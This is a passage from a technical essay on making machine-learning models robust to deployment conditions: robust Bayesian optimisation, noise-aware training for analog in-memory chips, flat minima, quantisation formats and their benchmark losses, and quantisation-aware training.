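The designer still has to choose the target τ, but "at least 80% of tool calls must succeed" is usually easier to justify than a limit on how far conditions can change. The answer can depend heavily on τ. If τ were 0.80, only the second value would qualify, and it would tolerate no change in conditions.

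### Limits of the search

All these methods become harder to use as the number of parameters, including noise factors, grows. *Targeted Variance Reduction* warns of this, and its brake problem had only five parameters. Training a large language model involves many more choices, so a developer would have to hold most of them constant and search over a few.

The number of trials is also a serious obstacle. The brake study used 100 simulations of several minutes each, but few developers could afford 100 full training runs of a large model. They could search with smaller models, but then model size would also differ between testing and use. Running trials in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. On an artificial function with six parameters, *Targeted Variance Reduction* found only slightly worse results with trials chosen in batches of five or ten than with trials chosen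 one at a time.

The methods save trials by testing each setting under only some conditions. As with combined arrays, this matters less when the noise acts after training. In that case, a developer may as well test each trained model on every backend and use the search only to choose the next training run.

A wrong Gaussian process can mislead the search without any obvious sign. The kernel above assumes that performance changes smoothly, but the compiler fault that affected Claude appeared only at certain batch sizes. If a search tested batch sizes on either side of a faulty one, the model could predict good performance at the faulty size with a small error bar. Bogunovic and colleagues use narrow dips in performance like this to prove their lower limit on the number of trials, because any method needs many trials to find them. Weichert and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies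 on a correct model. They suggest occasionally testing the setting the model predicts to be best, which can reveal a poor model but doesn't fix it.

The search also provides no information about the effect of a noise factor that stays constant throughout the trials. If every trial runs on vLLM, adding more trials won't show how the settings perform on Ollama.

### Applications to AI since 2025

Few studies since 2025 seem to apply robust Bayesian optimisation to model training, and possibly none apply it to configuring language models. One example is *BONSAI* (2025), which tunes the training settings of an image classifier. The classifier trains on clean images and is then tested on images with random noise added to two rows. Eight versions of the test each add noise to a different pair of rows, and the search looks for settings with the best worst-case accuracy. This is a robust-design problem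 because the noise never appears in training, but the problem is small and the list of disturbances is known.

Chemical engineers use these methods more. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) review work on tuning controllers and designing chemical processes. Their own system lets an expert compare possible experiments by predicted performance, uncertainty and robustness to small errors in the recipe. They tested it on a simulated cell culture with eight settings.

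In 2018, Bogunovic and colleagues suggested tuning neural networks as future work. They thought broad peaks among training settings might also give better results on new data, but said this needed further investigation. Researchers were already debating a similar idea about flat regions among a network's weights.

Decoding parameters may be a better place to start than training settings because testing them requires no training. Temperature and the cutoff for improbable tokens are also numeric, and small changes in them should usually have small effects on average accuracy. A developer could treat five backends as the noise factor and use StableOpt to choose which combination to run next on a benchmark.

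## Training models to tolerate errors in their own weights

The searches in the previous section vary a few settings and don't change a model once it is trained. Training is also a search, over millions or billions of weights, and a developer can change it to look for weights that still work when each one is slightly wrong.

Models that run on analog in-memory chips need to be trained to tolerate errors in their weights. These chips store each weight as a physical property of a tiny device, and no two devices are exactly alike, so the stored weights vary from their intended values, much as factory parts vary in size. Models on ordinary chips rarely need this training because digital memory stores each number exactly.

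### How an analog chip stores a weight

On a digital chip, moving weights from memory to the processor can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. An analog in-memory chip avoids this by doing the arithmetic in the memory that stores the weights. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) cite projections that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's A100 GPU for models that fit on the analog chip.

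The chip stores each weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a device. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows of a grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage across it times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. Voltages of 1 and 2 across conductances of 3 and 4 give a current of 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Sums of products like this one take up most of a neural network's running time. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between two conductances. Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages and the currents back into digital numbers, and both conversions involve some rounding.

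The stored weights are wrong for several reasons. The same electrical pulse produces different conductances in different devices. The chip corrects most of this spread by repeatedly writing a value, reading it back and adjusting it, and the error that remains is called *programming error*. *Read noise* makes the conductance appear to fluctuate from one reading to the next. *Drift* changes the conductance over time, and in phase-change memory (PCM), one of the main types of device, it gradually falls.

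*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) added simulated programming errors, modelled on a 64-core PCM chip, to the weights of Phi-3-mini, a language model with over three billion weights. The model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.03% to 62.02%. Its score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 79.91% to 58.48%, with a standard deviation of 8.10 points over ten random draws of the errors. Each physical chip has its own draw of errors, which stays fixed until someone reprograms the chip, so a buyer could get one that scores much lower than 58%.

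### Training with simulated errors

*Noise-aware training*, which chip designers also call hardware-aware training, exposes the model to such errors in advance. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random disturbance for every weight.
2. Run some training examples through the network with the disturbed weights, and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight.
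4. Use the gradient to update the clean weights, and discard the disturbance.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.37, an input of 2, a correct output of 1, and squared error as its loss. A disturbance of +0.03 makes the weight 0.40 and the output 0.80. The gradient is 2 × (0.80 − 1) × 2 = −0.8, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the clean weight rises by 0.08, from 0.37 to 0.45. The next step draws a new disturbance. If the program updated the disturbed weight instead, old disturbances would accumulate in the model.

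Büchel and colleagues drew each disturbance from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in the same channel (the weights that feed one output). They had no access to Phi-3-mini's training data, so they used the model to generate 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained the noisy copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. This took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs.

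Under the simulated programming error, the trained model averaged 66.22%, recovering about half of the eight points the original lost. Its GSM8K score was 71.35%, and the standard deviation across draws fell from 8.10 points to 0.97. The true gain is probably larger, since the trained model also ran with 8-bit converters and the original did not. With converters but no weight errors, the trained model averaged 68.44%, 1.6 points below the original.

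Weight errors can affect safety as well as accuracy. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of a set of harmful prompts when its weights had no errors and 73.3% when they did. The version trained to tolerate errors refused 80.7% with errors present. Llama-3.2-1B, the other model in the study, showed no such drop even before this training, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

### Why random errors favour flat minima

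Noise-aware training minimises the average loss over random errors in the weights, which is the first criterion for a robust choice. A short derivation shows what kind of weights this favours.

Let *L* be the loss, *w* the clean weights and ε the disturbances. Assume that the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance *s*². If they are small, then:

*L*(*w* + ε) ≈ *L*(*w*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *H*ᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

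Here *g*ᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight *i*. *H* is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Now average over the disturbances. The terms with *g*ᵢ vanish because each disturbance averages zero. The products of two different disturbances also average zero because they are independent, and each εᵢ² averages *s*². That leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian:

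E[*L*(*w* + ε)] ≈ *L*(*w*) + (*s*²/2) Σᵢ *H*ᵢᵢ

The sum is the *trace* of the Hessian, which is the total curvature. Training with random errors therefore penalises curvature, although the program never calculates a Hessian.

Suppose a network with one weight has two minima. At a distance *d* from each minimum, the losses are 0.10 + 200*d*² and 0.12 + 20*d*², so the second derivatives are 400 and 40. If errors in the weight have a mean of zero and a standard deviation *s* of 0.02, they increase the loss on average by *s*²/2 times the second derivative, which is 0.08 at the first minimum and 0.008 at the second. The expected losses are therefore 0.18 and 0.128. The first minimum has the lower loss under ordinary training, which ignores these errors, but the second is better under noise-aware training because it is flatter.

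The better choice changes where 0.10 + 200*s*² equals 0.12 + 20*s*², at an *s* of about 0.0105. The sharp minimum is better on chips with smaller errors.

In *ABNAT*, a conference paper released in advance in October 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) report a similar switch in a real network. They simulated an analog chip running ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on photographs in 100 classes. When the conductances varied with a standard deviation of 5%, the ordinary model scored 86.28% and the noise-trained one 84.98%. At 10%, the ordinary model fell to 64.34% and the noise-trained one to 79.23%.

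The formula is less reliable for large models. It holds only for small errors, but a trace with billions of terms can be large even if the loss curves very little for any single weight. It also assumes independent errors, whereas drift lowers many conductances together, so the products of different weights' errors no longer average to zero. A shared error is easier to correct, though. If every conductance falls by 5%, the chip can divide its outputs by 0.95. Karfakis and Gupta apply a correction of this kind.

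### The worst error instead of a random one

*Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the worst-case counterpart of noise-aware training. It looks for weights whose loss stays low under the most damaging disturbance of a given total size ρ:

min over *w* of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε)

The method approximates the worst disturbance, because finding it exactly would be too slow. It calculates the gradient *g*, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest (ε = ρ*g*/‖*g*‖), and calculates the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradient calculations, whereas noise-aware training can use one.

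In the one-weight example, a radius of 0.02 gives worst-case losses of 0.18 and 0.128, the same as the averages. With many weights, the two methods can rank minima differently. For example, a network of 100 weights might have two equally low minima, the first with a curvature of 400 for one weight and zero for the rest, and the second with a curvature of 10 for every weight. Random errors do less damage at the first minimum because its total curvature is 400 rather than 1,000, but the worst error does less damage at the second because its largest curvature is 10 rather than 400. Since programming errors are random, the average is usually the better model of an analog chip.

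Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, compared the methods on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Sharpness-aware minimisation helped somewhat, training with weights rounded to 4 bits helped more, and noise-aware training helped most. They explain that analog noise can be large, affects every stage of the calculation and accumulates from layer to layer. But the test also favoured noise-aware training, because that model had trained with the same kind of noise the test simulated, which acts on the activations (the values that pass between layers). Sharpness-aware minimisation disturbs the weights instead.

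### The rescaling objection

Measures of flatness depend on how a network's weights express its calculation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3, and so by 6 overall. A network with weights of 20 and 0.3 gives the same outputs. But adding 0.1 to every weight changes the product to 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51 in the first network and 20.1 × 0.4 = 8.04 in the second. If the loss is the squared difference between the product and 6, the trace of the Hessian, one measure of flatness, is 26 for the first network and about 800 for the second at their original weights.

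The objection most weakens the claim that flat minima predict better results on new data. Two networks that compute the same function give the same results on any data, so a sharpness measure that is 30 times higher for one than for the other can't by itself explain how well they do.

One way to remove the difference between the two networks is to make each disturbance proportional to the weight it changes. Raising every weight by 5% then gives 2.1 × 3.15 = 6.615 in the first network and 21 × 0.315 = 6.615 in the second.

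On an analog chip, the hardware fixes the scale of the errors in the weights. An array of devices has a limited range of conductances, and the largest weight has to fit within it. Karfakis and Gupta write the error in a weight as the error in its conductance times a scale factor, which many designs share across a whole array. Suppose the error is 1% of the largest weight in the array. If that weight is 3, every weight has an error of about 0.03. If rescaling the network raises one weight to 20, the error in all the others rises to about 0.2. Two networks that give identical outputs on a digital chip can therefore differ in accuracy on an analog one, and sharpness measured in the chip's own units reflects a real difference.

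A designer can choose the version of the network that suits the chip. Büchel and colleagues clip the weights after every training update, limiting each to a fixed multiple of its channel's standard deviation. Limiting the few very large weights lets the rest use more of the conductance range. In their tests on language models, clipping improved robustness more than training with random disturbances did, and using both worked best.

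Karfakis and Gupta use a method that involves no training. They multiply the weights by a rotation matrix before programming the chip, then undo the rotation digitally on the outputs. For example, one rotation turns the values 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which halves the peak while keeping the sum of squares at 64. The full method also rotates the inputs and subtracts their average. In a simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming, it raised the average score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, from 27.0% to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% without analog errors.

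They also reproduced the test conditions of Büchel and colleagues to compare rotation with noise-aware training:

| Model under simulated errors | Unmodified | Noise-aware training | Rotation, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Noise-aware training did better than rotation on both models, but by only 1.3 points on the larger one. Rotation needs no GPUs for retraining and adds less than 1% to the operations needed to run the model, so it is worth trying first. An earlier rotation method, SpinQuant, did very badly in Büchel and colleagues' tests. However, it also rounded the weights to 4 bits, and Karfakis and Gupta point out that rotations designed for digital chips ignore the boundaries between analog arrays.

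### When the real noise differs from the training noise

The developer has to choose a noise level for training, but the level on a real chip varies with temperature, with age and from one chip to another. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained at one level did best at that level and lost accuracy as the actual noise moved away from it.

Their remedy, *variance-aware noisy training*, draws a new noise level σ for each training image:

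σ ~ N(ασ₀, θ)

σ₀ is the level measured on the chip, α shifts the average, and θ is the standard deviation of the levels. They settled on an α of 0.45 and a θ of roughly 0.4σ₀. For a chip with a noise level of 1.0, training therefore uses levels centred on 0.45, and only occasionally one above 1.0.

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and measured the area under the curve. They divided it by the area under an ideal curve, which at every noise level uses a model trained for exactly that level. The paper's main results are these ratios, which are easy to mistake for accuracies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the ratio rose from 72.3% with ordinary noise-aware training to 97.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, it rose from 38.5% to 89.9%. The added robustness hardly changed accuracy at the measured noise level on CIFAR-10.

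The size of the gain depends on the wide test range, where the highest noise level is 30 times the lowest. A chip whose noise stays within 10% of the measured level would benefit much less. The method also did little for low-noise chips. With a measured level of 0.1, the ratio on CIFAR-10 rose only from 37.9% to 43.2%.

Training for too much noise can also reduce accuracy. Yao and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny for conductance errors of 20% and then ran it without errors. It scored 69.59%, whereas the ordinary model scored 86.28% even with errors of 5%. Their own method scored 79.29% in the same test.

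Drawing the noise level at random trains the model for more conditions, but the noise still has the same shape. Büchel and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Phi-3-mini, using errors modelled on resistive memory, a different type of device. The model scored 7.05 points higher than a version trained only to tolerate rounding. When they doubled the PCM programming error instead, the advantage was 20.62 points. These results are good evidence that the model had learned to tolerate more than the particular noise pattern it trained on.

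### Errors without a usable gradient

In the one-weight example, raising the clean weight by 0.01 also raises the disturbed weight by 0.01, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Many hardware effects don't work this way. If a converter rounds a value, a small change in the weight usually leaves the result unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero and training stops. Other effects are modeled with slow physical simulations that a training program can't practically differentiate.

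The *straight-through* method uses the full simulation in the forward pass but ignores it when calculating gradients. The program calculates the clean output, runs the simulator to get the noisy output, and adds the difference to the clean output as a constant. If the clean output is 0.74 and the simulator gives 0.80, the constant is 0.06. The loss uses 0.80, and the gradient is −0.8, as before, no matter how complicated the simulator is.

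Researchers first used this method for rounding. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, applied it to a simulator that includes programming error, temperature, voltage loss along the wires and the loss of stored values over time. Their justification is that the straight-through gradient should still point roughly the right way. If its error is unrelated to the gradient itself, and *r* is the size of the error relative to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the straight-through and exact gradients is about:

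1 / √(1 + *r*²)

Even when the error is as large as the gradient, the angle is only 45 degrees, so a small step should still reduce the loss.

The assumption that the error is unrelated to the gradient can fail. Suppose a device is already at its highest conductance and a larger weight would reduce the loss. Raising the weight changes nothing on the chip, so the error cancels the gradient and the exact gradient is zero. The straight-through gradient still keeps pushing the weight up.

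Feng and colleagues report gains of up to 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where a network called VGG-11 reached 89.90% at the highest noise level. The comparison appears to be with models trained without noise, so it supports noise-aware training in general more than the straight-through method in particular. Their training curves are more relevant. When they calculated gradients through the noisy operations for a small GPT-2 model, the loss stayed near 4.0, while the straight-through version fell to about 1.0, close to training without noise. Each step took 0.608 seconds instead of 1.172 and needed 38% less memory at its peak. (The paper claims a speed-up of 2.2 times, but these timings give 1.9.)

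### Transformers and adapters

Most noise-aware training methods evaluate a model only by its final output. Yao and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses *attention* to set how much each part of the input influences every other part, and errors in the weights alter these settings increasingly in later layers.

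The method runs two copies of the model. The clean copy stays frozen, and the noisy copy learns from three losses: one for correct answers, one for matching the clean copy's output probabilities and one for matching its attention. With conductance errors of 20%, ViT-Tiny scored 2.09% without special training, 58.86% with ordinary noise-aware training, 62.45% when it also matched the outputs, and 70.14% when it matched both outputs and attention. Matching attention in only the last four of twelve layers gave nearly the same average accuracy and halved the extra training time.

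Across noise conditions, changes in attention correlated closely with lost accuracy (0.96). Both grow with the noise, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Training on attention alone gave 12.91% accuracy at the 20% noise level, far below ordinary noise-aware training. Stable attention therefore seems to help a model that is also trained to give the right output, but it can't replace that training.

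The language results are far from practical use. The method reduced Pythia-2.8B's *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss, from 2,330 to 941. At 941, the model was about as uncertain as if it were guessing among 941 equally likely tokens.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so other researchers train *adapters*, small added matrices that correct a layer's output while its original weights stay frozen. The layer then computes *Wx* + *BAx*, with a fixed scaling factor on *BAx*, and training changes only *A* and *B*. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised the accuracy of an analog version of Llama 3.1 8B from 37.98% to 70.74% on a reasoning task, still about 15 points below the digital version.

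That method runs the adapters on digital processors. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put them on the analog arrays too. This makes the adapters harder to train, because an analog device can change its conductance only in steps, and most training updates are smaller than a step. Li and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the updates in digital memory. If the step is 0.02 and each update is 0.003, the weight stays the same for six updates. The seventh brings the total to 0.021, so the chip changes the weight by one step and carries 0.001 forward.

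They also rescale the frozen weights, relying on the same fact as the rescaling objection, that multiplying a column of weights by ten and dividing its input by ten leaves the result unchanged. This stops one very large input from setting the converter's range for all the others. A few remaining large inputs to the adapters go through a separate path that the simulation treats as free of input errors.

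With 7-bit input converters and 2% input noise, these changes to the inputs raised Llama-3-8B's score on a question-answering test from 24.49 to 43.55 out of 100, compared with 47.84 for perfect inputs. Without the running total, the score was only 28.73. Rescaling the frozen weights accounted for most of the gain, reaching 42.01 without the error-free path, which is reassuring because a real chip might not be able to provide that path. The simulated chip held only part of the attention weights, in the first six layers, so a model running entirely on analog arrays could behave differently.

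### Simulated noise and physical chips

All of these comparisons come from simulations, some much closer to real hardware than others. Büchel and colleagues used a noise model from an actual PCM chip. Wang and colleagues added normally distributed noise at levels earlier work had reported for analog hardware. Li and colleagues state that they did not measure physical devices, running time or energy.

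Researchers have tested noise-aware training on physical chips, but with smaller networks. According to Büchel and colleagues, researchers had validated these methods on recent chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights, less than a sixtieth the size of Phi-3-mini. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a small transformer, on an analog chip. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* reports measurements on a physical 28-nanometre chip, but it tests a more accurate way to write the weights rather than a way to train the model.

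Training and testing often use closely related noise models, and a simulation can't reveal an error that it leaves out. A stronger test would be to program one trained model onto several chips and measure each one repeatedly over days or weeks. The measurements would reflect differences between chips, drift, and any errors common to all the chips that the simulation left out.

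## Choosing training settings that survive lower precision

Operators of digital hardware often make a model's weights less precise on purpose, whereas an analog chip corrupts them unintentionally. *Quantisation* means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits per weight and a little over 4 GiB in a typical 4-bit format. The 4-bit version also generates text faster, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for every token and there is less data to read. Whoever runs a model chooses its precision, as they do the inference backend, so precision is a noise factor for a developer who publishes a model.

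### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A quantiser therefore splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own *scale*, which is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.18 and 0.04, and the quantiser uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, so that the largest weight fits. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 2 and 0. When the model runs, the program multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.20 and 0. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05.

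If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would have to rise to 0.40. The other three weights would then round to −0.40, 0 and 0. The outlier would be exact, but the 0.18 would be lost and the −0.33 would be less accurate than before.

Smaller blocks limit this damage because an outlier affects only its own block, but every block has to store a scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that the basic formats in llama.cpp use blocks of 32 weights. A 16-bit scale for each block adds half a bit per weight. The newer "K" formats use blocks of 256 weights, divided into smaller groups that each have their own scale.

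For a block whose largest weight has size *a*, the step with *b* bits is roughly:

Δ ≈ 2*a* / (2^*b* − 1)

If the errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their variance is Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step Δ, which roughly quadruples the variance.

Unlike the errors on analog chips, rounding errors are the same in every copy of the model, so a developer can test the exact weights that users will run. The developer can also round the weights so that their errors partly offset each other. Suppose two weights, 0.33 and 0.34, must be rounded to multiples of 0.10. Their inputs are always equal, so only the sum of the weights affects the output. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.30 and 0.30, which makes the sum 0.07 too low. GPTQ, a widely used method, would round the first weight to 0.30 and add the missing 0.03 to the second, which becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.40.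 The second weight is now further from its original value, but the sum is only 0.03 too high.

*Post-training quantisation* makes these changes after training has finished:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
2. Run some sample text through it to record the typical inputs to each layer.
3. Choose the scales and round the weights, compensating for errors where the method allows it.
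4. Test the rounded model.

Simple formats skip the second step, which runs sample text through the model. GPTQ needs this step to measure which inputs tend to occur together, and another method, AWQ, uses it to identify the weights that most need protection. If the sample text is unlike the text the model later processes, either method may protect the wrong things.

### Measured losses by format

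Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 llama.cpp formats and tested them all with the same software. The number in a format's name is roughly its bits per weight, and S, M and L stand for small, medium and large. The table shows nine of the formats. The average covers five benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness.

| Format | Reduction in file size | Average score | GSM8K (maths) | Perplexity |
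|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | – | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 46.9% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 59.0% | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.4% | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 70.8% | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 71.0% | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 73.1% | 68.78 | 74.07 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 |

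The losses are small down to about 4 bits. The format's design matters as well as the number of bits. Q4_K_S and Q4_0 files are almost the same size, but Q4_K_S averages 1.2 points higher. Q3_K_L is smaller than Q4_0 and also has a higher average.

The scores are weak evidence that Q5_0 is more accurate than the larger formats, though Kurt recommends it to users who care most about accuracy because it has the highest average. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at maths, and with 1,319 problems, each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.1 points from chance alone. Kurt also warns that the gains over the original may be noise. Perplexity rises steadily as the formats get smaller, and by that measure Q8_0 and Q6_K are closer to the original than Q5_0 is. The nine-point drop for Q3_K_S, however, is much too large to be chance.

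The accuracy lost at lower precision varies between models. *Hydra* (Taherin, Taghipour Anvari and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's Jetson chips for robots and other small devices, compared formats on 13 models with 1.2 to 8.5 billion weights. Q8_0 and Q6_K stayed close to the 16-bit version. Q4_K_M lowered accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common sense, by 0.78 points on average and by about 2.4 points for the worst-affected model. Fewer bits generally meant less energy per token, but Q6_K often drew more power and ran hotter than Q8_0, probably because its weights take more work to unpack.

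Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, also found that quantised versions of Llama 3.2 scored about the same as the 16-bit model. They used 1,531 multiple-choice questions, each answered with a single letter, and state that their test did not cover long answers.

### Long answers can lose much more

Rounding errors are less likely to derail a one-letter answer than a long one. If rounding gave every token a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently derailing the answer, a ten-token answer would fail 0.1% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would fail 63% of the time. Reasoning models do write answers this long, but real models can recover from some mistakes, so the effect of length isn't as simple as this calculation.

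Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The smallest, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, got these results on 500 competition maths problems:

| Version | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
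| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

Versions with only their weights at 4 bits largely kept their accuracy, and their reasoning was about as long as the original's. The label "4-bit" can be misleading, because the version in the third row also rounds the activations and the cache, where the model keeps its earlier calculations. Larger models lost less accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ, a 14-billion-weight model lost only 4% on average.

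With 3-bit AWQ, the small model's errors rose from 72 to 265. In 139 of the 265, it reached the correct solution but then doubted or abandoned it, which the 16-bit model did only 19 times. Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. These hardly differed on mathematical symbols but differed a lot on words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where the original model was already uncertain.

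The researchers then lowered the scores of 50 such tokens during decoding. Without retraining, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and removed up to 58% of the "overthinking" errors, which is good evidence that hesitation causes some of the damage. But accuracy rose by at most 14.2%, so this change recovered only part of what 3-bit AWQ had lost.

A short limit on answer length can hide repetitive reasoning in a low-precision model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 16-bit and 2-bit models with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The short limits cut off repetitive reasoning early, so it looked no longer than normal reasoning. With the longest limit, the 2-bit model wrote much more, but its accuracy hardly improved. Developers should therefore test with the limit that users will have.

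Even a carefully quantised model can hit the length limit more often than the original. *QDA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents design quantisation recipes. One of its checkpoints hit the limit on 12 of 191 long answers, compared with 3 for the original model. In response, the agent added 1,200 of the quantised model's own long answers to the material used to adjust the scales. The final version scored 1.3 points higher than the best public recipe.

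Lower precision could also make a model worse at rare languages or at refusing harmful requests without changing its average score much. Kurt's benchmarks and those of Taherin and colleagues are in English and don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. As the previous section described, simulated analog errors made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer of them. Rounding disturbs a model differently and may not have that effect, but developers have good reason to check.

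### Training with the rounding included

*Quantisation-aware training* lets the model adapt to rounding before anyone deploys it. It resembles noise-aware training, except that the disturbance is the actual rounding error instead of a random draw:

1. Keep a high-precision copy of every weight.
2. At each training step, round a second copy in the same way as the deployed model.
3. Run the training examples through the rounded copy and calculate the loss.
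4. Calculate the gradient with the straight-through method.
5. Use the gradient to update the high-precision copy.
6. After the last training step, round the weights once more and publish them.

The high-precision copy lets small updates add up until they change the rounded weight, like the running total that Li and colleagues keep for analog adapters.

Post-training quantisation needs far fewer resources than quantisation-aware training, and anyone with the weights can do it. Quantisation-aware training needs training data and many GPUs. The developer also has to choose the format in advance, and a model trained for one format may have no advantage in another.

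Reasoning models write very long outputs and often lose a lot of performance when quantised, according to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. Moonshot therefore used quantisation-aware training on Kimi K2 Thinking, its reasoning model, after pretraining. It applied 4-bit weights only to the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. The resulting model generates text roughly twice as fast.

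*Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* gives the file size as 594 gigabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. Both models have about a trillion weights, so these sizes are about 4.8 and 8 bits per weight. The earlier model evidently didn't use 16-bit weights, so the saving is smaller than a change from 16 bits to 4 would give.

Moonshot AI reports all its benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking at 4-bit precision, so they describe the model that people can download. This is better than publishing 16-bit scores for a model that most users will run at 4 bits. But *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card, calls the speed-up "lossless", and the announcement gives no 16-bit scores to compare with. The results show that a 4-bit model can perform very well over hundreds of tool calls, but they don't show how much accuracy the model lost to rounding.

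Low-bit training doesn't always prevent endless reasoning. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) examined Qwen3-0.6B after a form of quantisation-aware training at an average of 2.79 bits per weight. On 200 maths problems, 95% of its answers hit the length limit, compared with 27% for the 16-bit version, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to continue correct text written by others, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Its remedy is to have the quantised model write the answers during training and a teacher model correct them. A model this small at under 3 bits is an extreme case, and Kimi K2 Thinking is far from it in size and precision.

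### Data volume, learning rate and averaging

Training choices unrelated to rounding can also affect how well a model tolerates it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that post-training quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data. They predicted that extra data would eventually make the quantised model worse. This would be a serious problem because developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to get models that are cheap to run.

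Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate explains most of this effect. Developers usually lower the learning rate, either gradually during training or in a short final phase. SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, trained at a constant learning rate for about ten trillion tokens. Its quantisation error (the percentage by which rounding raises the loss) rose early in training, then stayed fairly level, and jumped only when the learning rate began to fall.

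They tested the two explanations with a model of 160 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens, or 625 tokens per weight, and made separate versions by starting to lower the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion tokens. All the versions ended with similar quantisation errors. When they used the gradual schedule from the earlier work, the error grew with the amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. For a model of 70 million weights, some growth remained even with the constant rate. Data volume may therefore matter somewhat, but it isn't the main cause in these experiments.

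A higher learning rate also helped. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses before rounding, so ordinary tuning would give no reason to prefer either, but the model trained at 0.003 had the lower loss afterwards. A developer who expects users to quantise the model should choose the higher rate, which had no apparent drawback in this experiment. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher rates led to flatter minima, which would explain the result, though they don't claim to have proved the cause.

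A fair comparison between models uses their loss after quantisation, not how much quantisation raises it. If one model's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.60 and another's from 2.62 to 2.65, the second is less sensitive to quantisation, but the first is still better.

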